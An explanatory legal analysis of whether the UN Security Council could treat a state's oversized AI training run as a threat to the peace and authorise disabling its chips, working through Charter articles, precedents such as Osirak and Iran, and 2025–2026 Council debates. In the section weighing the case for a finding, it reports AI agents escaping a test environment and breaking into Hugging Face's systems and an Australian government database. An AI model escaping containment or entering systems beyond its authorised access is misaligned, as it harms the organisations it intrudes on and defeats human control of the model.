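# UN Security Council authorisation as a legal basis for disabling a state's AI compute

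## What would the Security Council be asked to authorise?

The member states of the United Nations have given the fifteen-member Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Council take measures against a state that no other state may lawfully take alone. The Council can cut off a country's trade, order it to give up weapons and authorise other countries to use force against it. Chapter VII deals with threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression.

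Some researchers and campaigners fear that very powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and they want governments to agree on a limit to how large a system anyone may train. One possible response to a state that ignores the limit is for the Security Council to order or authorise the disabling of the chips on which that state trains its AI. The Council has debated AI repeatedly, up to November 2026, but it is not known to have ordered or authorised anything of the kind. The legal argument therefore has to rest on the Charter's text and on how the Council has dealt with other dangerous technologies, above all Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991.

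### AI compute and four ways of disabling it

AI compute is the specialised chips used to train AI systems and the data centres that house them. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and thousands are wired together in a data centre to run the very large number of calculations that training requires. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and treat the total used in training as a key determinant of what the finished system can do.

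*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why chips are easier to regulate than algorithms or data. A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Very few firms make advanced chips, so governments can use export controls to keep them from a buyer. And regulators can count FLOP, so a law can set a limit in FLOP.

Disabling AI compute means making it unusable, which a state or an international body could do in four ways. One is a remote lock built into the chip itself. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each control a piece of its logic. Each block regularly needs a new cryptographic licence, and the chip stops working if the licences run out. The licence issuer could therefore shut down a data centre on another continent by withholding new licences.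 A milder scheme, from the research organisation RAND, would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired.

A cyber operation needs no built-in function of this sort. The attacker breaks into the data centre's systems and corrupts the software, or runs the equipment until it fails. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

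Supervised removal or destruction is slower and more thorough. Inspectors enter the data centre, check the chips against an inventory, and then ship them out of the country or watch them being crushed. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, without new technology, though it depends on the host state letting inspectors in. An armed attack on the building or its power supply does not require the state's consent, but it risks killing people and starting a war.

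The remote lock is the least violent of the four options, but also the least ready. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Built-in off-switches and remote disabling were both graded as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari graded the politics of remote disabling lower, as "speculative", because many states would refuse to let a foreign authority hold the switch. The study estimates that developing such hardware would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, stated in December 2025 that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and that its planned fleet-monitoring software could read data from chips but not change how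 they run.

Chip tracking has advanced faster than remote locking. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each GPU is and already covers more than 100,000 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). American lawmakers have also moved towards tracking. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up, which would have been a form of remote lock. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors and which Congress was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026, focuses on location. The text that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for a mechanism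 to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and periodic on-site audits would satisfy it. The feasibility of even these measures is disputed. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately called them feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), while an industry association to which Nvidia belongs called them "potentially infeasible".

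No one has shown that the chips now in the world's data centres have a lock that could be used to disable them, so if the Council acted in the next few years, it would have to rely almost entirely on the other three methods. Computing power that a state rents from a foreign cloud company is a partial exception, because the company can suspend the account. Suspension would not affect chips that the state or its own firms hold on their own premises.

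### What the Charter forbids and what the Council can permit

One legal obstacle to a state disabling another's AI compute on its own initiative is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force, but cyber operations are harder to classify. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors who wrote about sabotaging a rival's AI development for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, think that the vast majority of cyber operations fall short of force, though they note that many lawyers consider Stuxnet to have crossed that threshold.

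Below that line, the customary rule against intervention still applies. Under the International Court of Justice's test, a state breaks this rule if it coerces another state over a matter that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen, in the Lieber Institute volume, argue that much depends on the intended outcome. Their main example is data poisoning, which means secretly corrupting the material on which a rival trains its systems, and they believe a careful operator could do this without breaking the rule. Disabling compute looks harder to defend on the same test, because its purpose is to make a government stop doing something it has chosen to do.

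The ways round these rules that do not involve the Council are narrow. Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Corn and Jensen, in the Lieber Institute volume, judge it extremely unlikely that a state's development of AI would count as an armed attack, even an imminent one. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state uses to press another to meet its obligations. They may not involve force, and the target must already have breached a duty it owes to the injured state. The target could also consent, but a government that is serious about training a forbidden system has little reason to.

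A mandate is therefore attractive. It is a Council resolution that orders or authorises named actors to carry out a defined task. An order creates a duty, because Article 25 binds every member state to do what the Council decides, including a state the decision is directed against. An authorisation lifts the ban on force, or the rule against intervention, for states that are willing to act, but does not require others to take part.

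A target state would probably object that its AI industry is its own affair. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It seems these measures could be digital. *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (de Souza Dias, 2021), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that the Charter applies to digital technologies unless states explicitly exclude them, and that Chapter VII could support new kinds of measures, even "virtual" ones. That would leave room for a remote lock or a cyber operation. However, de Souza Dias describes her views as tentative, and she is writing about malicious cyber activity, not the training of AI.

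Under Article 39, the Council must find that there is aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace before it can choose between measures without armed force (Article 41) and measures with it (Article 42).

The resolution also has to win the vote. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Article 27 requires nine votes out of fifteen for any decision, and for a non-procedural decision those votes must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In the Council's practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, but its vote against is a veto, which defeats the resolution even if the other fourteen members vote in favour.

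### Osirak and resolution 487

In 1981 the Council had to respond after one state destroyed another's technology without a mandate. Iraq had bought the Osirak nuclear reactor from France in the late 1970s, and Israeli intelligence believed that Iraq meant to use it to produce plutonium for weapons. Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981. Twelve days later the Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and quotes Article 2(4). The resolution calls on Israel to refrain from such acts in future and to put its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards, and it considers Iraq entitled to redress for the damage. The Council's record of the vote shows that all fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's closest ally.

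The parallel with a raid on a data centre is close. A state saw that a rival had a technology with civilian and military uses, expected the rival to build a weapon with it, and struck before any weapon existed. The Council treated the strike as an unlawful use of force. It also affirmed the right of all states, "especially the developing countries", to pursue technological and nuclear development for peaceful purposes. A government accused of training dangerous AI would surely quote that passage.

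But the UN Security Council's resolution relied on Iraq's apparent compliance with nuclear rules, and an AI case might lack a comparable fact. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not joined, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had testified that its safeguards in Iraq were working satisfactorily. The resolution therefore leaves some doubt about how severely the Council would treat an attack on a state that inspectors had caught breaking the rules, although Article 2(4) makes no exception for such an attack. The resolution condemned Israel and found that Iraq deserved redress, but it imposed no sanctions. A state that feared an AI catastrophe might decide that it could accept a similar response.

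Ten years later the Council itself ordered the destruction of Iraq's weapons programmes and set up a body of inspectors, UNSCOM, to see to much of it. Destruction that had been illegal when Israel carried it out alone was now a legal duty for Iraq. Iraq had also invaded Kuwait and lost a war in the meantime, so the mandate was not the only difference between the two cases. Still, they show that the Council's authorisation makes the destruction lawful, lets other governments join in without breaking the law themselves, and obliges the target to cooperate.

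### The case of State A

Suppose that State A, which is not a permanent member of the Security Council, hosts 100,000 AI chips designed by a company based in a permanent member. Other governments discover that State A is using the chips to train a system above an internationally agreed limit, and State A refuses to stop.

The number of chips is realistic. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *NVIDIA and Partners Build America's AI Infrastructure* (2025), Nvidia and Oracle are working with the US Department of Energy to build Solstice, which is to be the department's largest AI supercomputer, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The limit is invented, because states have not agreed on one. A real limit would probably cap the calculations (FLOP) used in any single training run, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. They concede that any fixed cap would go out of date as better algorithms let developers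 reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so they propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly.

The Council would have less time to act here than it had with a reactor. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that regulatory proposals often use 10^20 operations per second as a marker for a large cluster and 10^25 FLOP as a first ceiling for training. A cluster that sustained 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 Blackwell chips can manage in practice, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days, about as long as the Council took to condemn the Osirak raid. If the ceiling were near these figures, State A could finish training before the Council voted. Unless inspectors spotted the preparations, the purpose of the mandate would then be to stop State A from running the system or training the next one.

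The legal position also depends on whether State A had accepted the limit. If it had, its training run would breach its obligations to the other parties, who might be entitled to take countermeasures, and the run would be much harder to present as a domestic matter. If it had not, the run would not breach any such obligation, and a binding Council decision might be the only legal ground for making State A stop.

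The mildest request would be for the Security Council to order State A to halt the run and let inspectors in to remove or destroy the chips. The states bringing the matter could also ask it to order the chip designer's home state to make the company cut off software updates and spare parts, and withhold licences if the chips were of a future kind that needed them. If State A refused to comply, they could ask the Council to authorise willing states to disable the data centre by a cyber operation or, in the most extreme case, an air strike. Each request would need nine votes and no veto, and the chip designer's home state is one of the five members with a veto.

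## Could the Council treat a state's AI development as a threat to the peace?

Before the Council could use coercion against State A, Article 39 would require it to find aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace. The governments bringing the case would have to persuade the Council that State A's training run is a threat to the peace, a phrase that the Charter does not define. The run is not an act of aggression, because State A has attacked nobody, and it is not a breach of the peace, which normally means that fighting has broken out.

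### How much discretion Article 39 leaves

Courts have rarely examined this power. One that did was the ICTY, the criminal tribunal that the Council set up in 1993 for the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first man it tried, argued that the Council had no authority to create a court. The tribunal's appeal judges rejected his argument in October 1995, in their *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction*.

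The judges wrote that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39. They thought an act of aggression was easier to determine legally, whereas a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". To interpret the phrase, they looked at the Council's past practice and how other countries had reacted. The Council had treated civil wars in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats to the peace, with the encouragement of the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The judges took this as evidence of a common understanding that the phrase includes wars inside a single country. By the same reasoning, it could come to include AI if the Council began treating AI as a threat to the peace and other UN members accepted this.

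The Council's discretion has limits, though the ICTY judges left them vague. They said that the Council was created by a treaty and is not above the law, so its findings must stay within the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations, listed in the Charter's first two articles. They saw no need to define the limits further, because there had been fighting in Yugoslavia long before the Council acted and Tadić no longer disputed that there was a threat. The decision is therefore weaker authority for a case like State A's, where there is no fighting. The first purpose in the Charter includes collective measures for the "prevention" of threats, which suggests that the Council need not wait for harm, but the first principle, the sovereign equality of all members, weighs against action.

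State A would also have trouble finding a court to hear its complaint. The International Court of Justice stated in 1971 that it has no power of judicial review over the decisions of other UN bodies. The ICTY judges held that a court may still examine the legality of a Council decision if it must do so to settle a case already before it, but that the wider the Council's discretion, the less there is to review. They gave a "manifest contradiction" with the Purposes and Principles as an example of when a court might intervene. Tadić also argued at his trial that the Council was inconsistent because it had set up no such tribunal for other wars, but this argument failed. If State A objected that the Council had ignored equally large training runs elsewhere, it would have a good political argument, though the Tadić case suggests the objection would be weak in law.

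### Weapons, terrorism and disease

In January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In a statement issued by the Council's president, the members called the spread of all weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, and committed to working against the spread of technology for researching or producing them. They also counted economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability among the threats to peace. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members but is not binding.

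Nine years later, the Council made binding rules to address a general danger. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001 after the attacks of 11 September, declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. The resolution did not target a particular country and had no end date. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the system created by the resolution was still operating 25 years later, and that members held tense talks in September 2026 over how a new statement on terrorism should refer to technology.

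Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is closer to the AI case, because the Council was trying to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but no terrorist group had set off a nuclear weapon or killed thousands of people with a chemical or biological one. The Council declared the proliferation of these weapons a threat to the peace. It ordered all states to refuse help to any non-state group seeking them and to control the materials involved. The resolution passed unanimously, although several governments objected that fifteen countries were legislating for the whole world.

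Both resolutions show that the Council can act on a danger that is general and still in the future. They are less helpful in showing what State A has done wrong, because they dealt with terrorist violence and weapons of mass destruction and mainly targeted private groups, whereas State A is a government using computers.

The Council dealt with a case closer to State A's in December 2006, when it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Enrichment makes fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs, and Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful. The Council acted under Chapter VII and referred to "proliferation risks", without expressly finding a threat to the peace. So the Council can restrict a technology even if it has civilian uses. However, Iran had already broken its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the danger of nuclear weapons was well known.

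The Council has also identified threats to the peace that don't involve weapons or violence. On 18 September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, all fifteen members voted for *Resolution 2177 (2014)*. Its text, first circulated as a draft (United Nations, 2014), determines that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" is a threat to international peace and security. A commentary in The Global Observatory later that year suggested that the Council was continuing to broaden what counts as such a threat.

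The Ebola finding is the most useful precedent for those who want to act on AI, because nobody had built a weapon or intended any harm. But it is a narrow precedent. The draft links the epidemic to the Council's usual concerns by warning of civil unrest, social tensions and a worse security climate in countries still recovering from war. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII or coerce anyone, and the affected governments wanted the help. State A would be the target of the measure and would resist it.

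### The climate draft of 2021

Seven years after the Ebola vote, the Council refused to extend the idea to climate change. Ireland and Niger had proposed a resolution that, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021), would have asked the UN Secretary-General for a report within two years on the security effects of climate change and encouraged peacekeeping missions to take them into account. It would not have imposed anything on any state. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, and twelve members voted for it on 13 December 2021, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained.

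The objections to treating climate change as a security concern would apply to AI almost word for word. China, India and Russia had sent the other members nearly identical letters saying that there was "no clear scientific background" for doing so. They argued that the matter belonged to the UN's climate convention, where all states take part, and that it was unfair for a small group to impose its view on the rest. India and Russia also worried about what might follow. Security Council Report quotes Russia's deputy ambassador as telling journalists that trying to use Chapter VII for climate change "might be very dangerous". After the vote, India's ambassador told the Council that it neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*.

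China and Russia opposed the climate draft, but both were more willing to discuss a danger in a particular place than to declare a whole subject a matter of international security. China's ambassador said the Council had already dealt with climate issues in its work on particular countries and should continue to do so, and Russia offered an alternative text limited to the Sahel region of Africa. By that standard, a finding that State A's training run is a threat would be more acceptable than a finding that advanced AI is a threat, which would look much more like the climate draft.

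Governments also change their positions. The United States resisted a similar climate draft in 2020 but supported the 2021 draft, after a change of president.

### The case for and against a finding on State A

The argument for finding a threat to the peace begins with harm that crosses borders, and there were some small examples in 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International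 Cooperation.

Both incidents show that a system can do things abroad that its developer did not intend, which makes it harder for State A to call its training run a purely domestic matter. But neither endangered peace between states, and both are awkward to cite against State A because the developer was an American company.

Supporters of a finding would also say that waiting is too dangerous. In September 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and that governments should plan for this even if the probability is small (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, an automatic transcript of the debate). If he is right, a rule that the Council must wait for visible harm would be useless in the worst cases. The Council did not apply such a rule to nuclear terrorism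 in 2004. It might also have little time to act, because State A's chips could finish a large training run in days.

On the other side, State A has no weapon and has not threatened anyone. A trained AI system can help design a pathogen or attack a computer network, but it can also write software and read medical scans, and nobody can be sure of the balance between harmful and beneficial abilities before training is complete. The Osirak resolution affirmed every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes. In November 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council much the same about emerging technologies and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

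The size of the risk is also in dispute. A loss of control has not happened, so there are no victims to count, as there were when the Council acted on Ebola, and experts describe the danger differently. At the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had been the victim of the July attack but still warned the same meeting against fear-based narratives. He said that the biggest risk lies in a few companies and countries having powerful AI while others do not, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Destroying State A's chips while leaving those of the leading AI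 powers running would widen that gap.

This objection would be somewhat weaker if a trusted body confirmed the facts. In 1981 the IAEA could tell the Council what its inspectors had seen in Iraq. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 and which Bengio co-chairs. It has published an account of the Hugging Face attack, but its job is to assess scientific evidence, and it does not inspect data centres.

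The worry about stretching the Council's remit is harder to answer with evidence. If a large calculation can be a threat to the peace, the Council could say the same of a gene-editing laboratory or a satellite network, and states without a permanent seat would have most to fear from that. The Council could meet part of this concern with a narrow finding, based on State A's refusal to respect a limit it had accepted and on evidence about what this particular system might do. The Council has treated defiance as a threat before. In March 1992 it found that Libya's failure to show that it had given up terrorism, and to respond fully to the Council's earlier requests, was a threat to international peace and security.

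On balance, the law would permit the Council to treat State A's AI development as a threat to the peace. The Council has wide discretion, it has acted on future dangers and on civilian technology before, and no court is likely to stop it. The case would be much weaker if State A had never agreed to a limit, because the Council would then rely almost entirely on a contested prediction about the technology.

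### The Council's debates on AI

The Council has shown growing interest in AI since 2023 but has not found a state's AI development to be a threat to the peace. Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Delegates called for an ethical and responsible governance framework, and Secretary-General António Guterres warned about hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The United States held the second formal meeting in December 2024, and members have also organised informal ones, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

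South Korea's president chaired the next large debate, on 24 September 2025. Speakers raised issues including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and access to computing power. *AI on the Agenda*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, took this breadth as a sign that the Council needed to narrow its focus. On 31 December 2025 four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security, which was not a decision of the Council. The statement acknowledged both the technology's potential and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

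The meeting of 23 September 2026 is the most relevant to State A. Chaired by France's foreign minister, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possibility that humans lose control of them. BNN Bloomberg reports that Bengio told members they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone. That is close to the language of Article 39, but Bengio was an invited expert, and only the Council's members can make a finding under that article. According to Xinhua, he and the three company heads asked for common standards, ways to verify commitments and a system for reporting incidents, and none of the requests it reports was for the Council to use its coercive powers.

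Two months later, on 24 November, the Council debated how to resolve conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He described an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries, and asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, with independent oversight. He wanted states to pursue this through two General Assembly creations, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Opponents of the climate draft had likewise wanted to keep climate change in a forum open to every state.

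### What the permanent members have said

The United States has changed its position the most. At the meeting it chaired in December 2024, the British deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked it for its leadership in AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, under President Trump, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

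Kratsios returned in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Shang and Tan (2026) add in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, that he refused to accept AI's rapid progress as a reason to pause it. The United States therefore objects to the premise of the State A case, that governments have agreed on a limit and want someone to enforce it.

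According to Shang and Tan, Russia's deputy ambassador told the same meeting that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus. State A could use this position to argue that its training run is a domestic matter.

China has been friendlier to international rules. In September, Fu called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. In November, he urged support for the United Nations as the main channel for governing technology and, according to Xinhua, said that states should oppose "using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states". He probably had American export controls in mind, but the phrase would also cover an American company locking chips in a foreign data centre. A Council mandate would answer the legal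 part of that complaint, but it might not change China's view of who should control the locks.

France came closest to making the argument that Article 39 requires. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France said that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This argument builds on resolution 1540, in which the Council declared the spread of chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. It would cover a system that can help someone make such weapons, but not obviously one whose main danger is that its developers might lose control of it.

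According to Shang and Tan, Britain's foreign secretary told the meeting that governments must ensure that AI is safe, AI companies are transparent and countries are better prepared for accidents. In their account, neither Britain nor France proposed coercion against a state. A government's vote on a particular country is hard to predict from a general speech, but the speech shows which arguments the government has publicly committed to.

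After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows that the two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The channel does not commit either country to limit training or act against a third state. It might still matter in a case like State A's, because the Council could settle the dispute over facts more easily if Washington and Beijing shared an account of what a dangerous system had done.

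Little legal groundwork exists for such a finding. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a study by the Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps in the Council's readiness, one of which is that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The study mainly covers AI in conflict, such as automated targeting, disinformation and cyberattacks. Training a powerful system in peacetime is even further from the situations the Council is used to. The study recommends regular expert briefings, closer attention to AI in the Council's work on individual countries, and a clarification of how Article 39 applies. It rules out a dedicated AI body for now because the permanent members do not agree enough to create one.

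According to the same study, the debates themselves have some legal value, because states that repeatedly describe AI as a matter of international peace and security contribute to the practice from which customary law develops. The ICTY judges also relied on practice when they accepted that civil wars could be threats to the peace, but they cited Council decisions about actual wars.

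## Which Chapter VII power covers disabling chips?

If the Council found that State A's training run was a threat to the peace, it could choose between temporary measures under Article 40, measures without armed force under Article 41 and armed force under Article 42. The Council can order any member to apply a measure under Article 41 but can only invite members to use force under Article 42.

### Article 40: ordering a pause

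Article 40 of the United Nations Charter allows the Security Council to call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, which are meant to stop a situation from getting worse while the Council considers what else to do. These measures do not affect anyone's rights or claims. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* gives ceasefires, troop withdrawals and access for humanitarian aid as typical examples.

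The Council has also used Article 40 to demand a halt to technical work. On 31 July 2006, it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment by the end of August and said it intended to adopt measures under Article 41 if Iran refused. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions nearly five months after its demand.

The Council could similarly demand a pause from State A. This would be easier to justify than destroying the chips, because the Council would not have to settle how dangerous the system was. Lawyers disagree about whether a measure under Article 40 is always binding, since its phrase "call upon" usually introduces a request. In Iran's case the Council avoided the problem by stating that it was making the suspension mandatory. The bigger weakness is that only State A can carry out the pause, so the chips keep running if it ignores the demand. A month's notice is also far too long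 for a training run that takes days. But Article 40 requires the Council to "duly take account" of a refusal, so State A's defiance would strengthen the case for stronger measures.

### Article 41: measures without armed force

Article 41 allows the Council to decide on "measures not involving the use of armed force". These may include cutting economic relations, transport links, diplomatic relations and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The list, written in 1945, does not mention computer chips.

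That omission is not a serious obstacle, because the words "may include" introduce a list of examples. The Council has read them that way. The United Nations counts the criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and a fund to compensate victims of an invasion, as Article 41 measures, although the article mentions neither courts nor funds. The judges in the Tadić case, whose own court's legal basis depended on the point, also held that the list gives only examples and that a measure need only avoid the use of force.

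Some lawyers have applied the article to computer networks. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (ed. Schmitt, 2013) contains the conclusions of about twenty experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It does not bind states, but governments and scholars often consult it. Under Rule 18, the Security Council's non-forceful measures can include cyber operations. The experts thought the article's phrase "other means of communication" plainly allowed the Council to interrupt a state's internet links. They pointed out that in 2001 the UN's sanctions monitors had raised the possibility of cutting the internet connections of UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement.

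In State A's case, though, the reference to communications is of limited help. Cutting the country's external links would stop it from renting computing power abroad or downloading new software. But a training run could continue if its software and data were already on site, because the chips in a data centre exchange data over cables inside the building. The reference to economic relations is more useful, because it covers the sale of chips, spare parts, software and cloud services.

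### Article 42: armed force by willing states

Under Article 42 the Council may take action "by air, sea, or land forces", including a blockade, if it considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The word "would" means the Council does not have to try sanctions first. Schmitt and the other experts read the article this way, as do Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*. Both men were on the editorial committee of the Tallinn Manual, so their opinion is not fully independent. Being able to skip sanctions matters for State A because an embargo might take months to have any effect.

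The Council may also authorise force earlier than a state acting alone could lawfully use it. Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, concludes that the Council may do so against a threat that is not yet imminent.

The Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements under Article 43 promising forces to the Council, but no state ever did, and the UN has no army of its own. The Council therefore relies on states that are willing to fight. In November 1990 it authorised the countries cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" against Iraq unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January 1991. The Soviet government had been reluctant to mention force explicitly, and this wording let everyone understand that force was included. Graham calls the phrase a euphemism and counts about 170 authorisations of force in such terms since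 1990, many of them renewals. The Council sets the aim, and the participating states usually supply and command the forces.

More than thirty years of practice have made it hard to defend the view, which some lawyers used to hold, that the Security Council cannot use Article 42 without the agreements provided for in Article 43.

Few lawyers would read "air, sea, or land forces" in Article 42 so literally as to exclude a cyber unit. Schmitt and the other experts agreed that states could use cyber capabilities to carry out Article 42 action, and that permission to use "all necessary measures" includes cyber operations. De Souza Dias supports the same conclusion with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses.

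### Classifying the ways of disabling State A's chips

The table gives the most likely legal basis for each method, assuming that State A has refused to cooperate, except where it hands over the chips itself.

| Method | Likely basis | Could the Council order states to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off software updates, spare parts or cloud access | Article 41 | Yes |
| Remote lock | Article 41, but disputed | Yes, if Article 41 applies |
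| Seizing chips in transit, or receiving them from State A | Article 41 | Yes |
| Seizing chips inside State A with troops | Article 42 | No, only authorise it |
| Cyber operation that ruins hardware | Article 42, but disputed | No, if Article 42 applies |
| Air strike | Article 42 | No, only authorise it |

The top and bottom rows are easy to classify. Cutting off updates and cloud accounts is an ordinary embargo applied to a new product, and an air strike is armed force.

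Whether seizing chips falls under Article 41 or Article 42 depends largely on where the chips are. In June 2009 the Council acted under Article 41 when it required all states to seize banned North Korean cargo found during inspections. It could treat a shipment of chips to State A in the same way. Using warships to stop all such shipments by force would be closer to a blockade, which Article 42 names. If the chips are already inside State A, no force is involved when the government hands them over as ordered, but sending soldiers to break into the data centre would clearly be a use of force.

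Cyber operations are harder to classify, because it is not obvious when they count as force. Schmitt and the other experts judge an operation by its scale and effects, and treat it as force if it does what a bomb would have done. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg likewise say it is generally agreed that damaging or destroying objects is a use of force, unless the harm is minor. An operation that overheated 100,000 advanced chips until they failed would destroy equipment worth billions of dollars, so on this test it belongs under Article 42.

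The Tallinn Manual discusses a very similar hypothetical case, in which a state is developing nuclear weapons, has ignored the Council's demands and has withstood economic sanctions. It concludes that the Council could authorise member states to disrupt the programme with cyber operations, and gives this as an example of action under Article 42.

Little state practice supports the effects test, however. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, note that no state has publicly claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. The Charter's wording also leaves room for another reading, because Article 2(4) bans "force" whereas Article 41 excludes only "armed force". Schmitt and the other experts treat the two thresholds as the same. A government that wanted to keep a destructive cyber operation under Article 41 could argue that malicious software is not armed force. That argument would be hard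 to win, since the result for State A is much the same as if someone had bombed the chips.

The remote lock is the hardest case to classify. It damages nothing, and whoever holds the keys can reverse it. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg discuss a comparable operation, one that disables the computers controlling a state's nuclear weapons, and think that an outage of a few seconds or a couple of minutes might not be a use of force but that a longer one probably would be. If duration were decisive, locking State A's chips for months would be a use of force even though the chips were undamaged.

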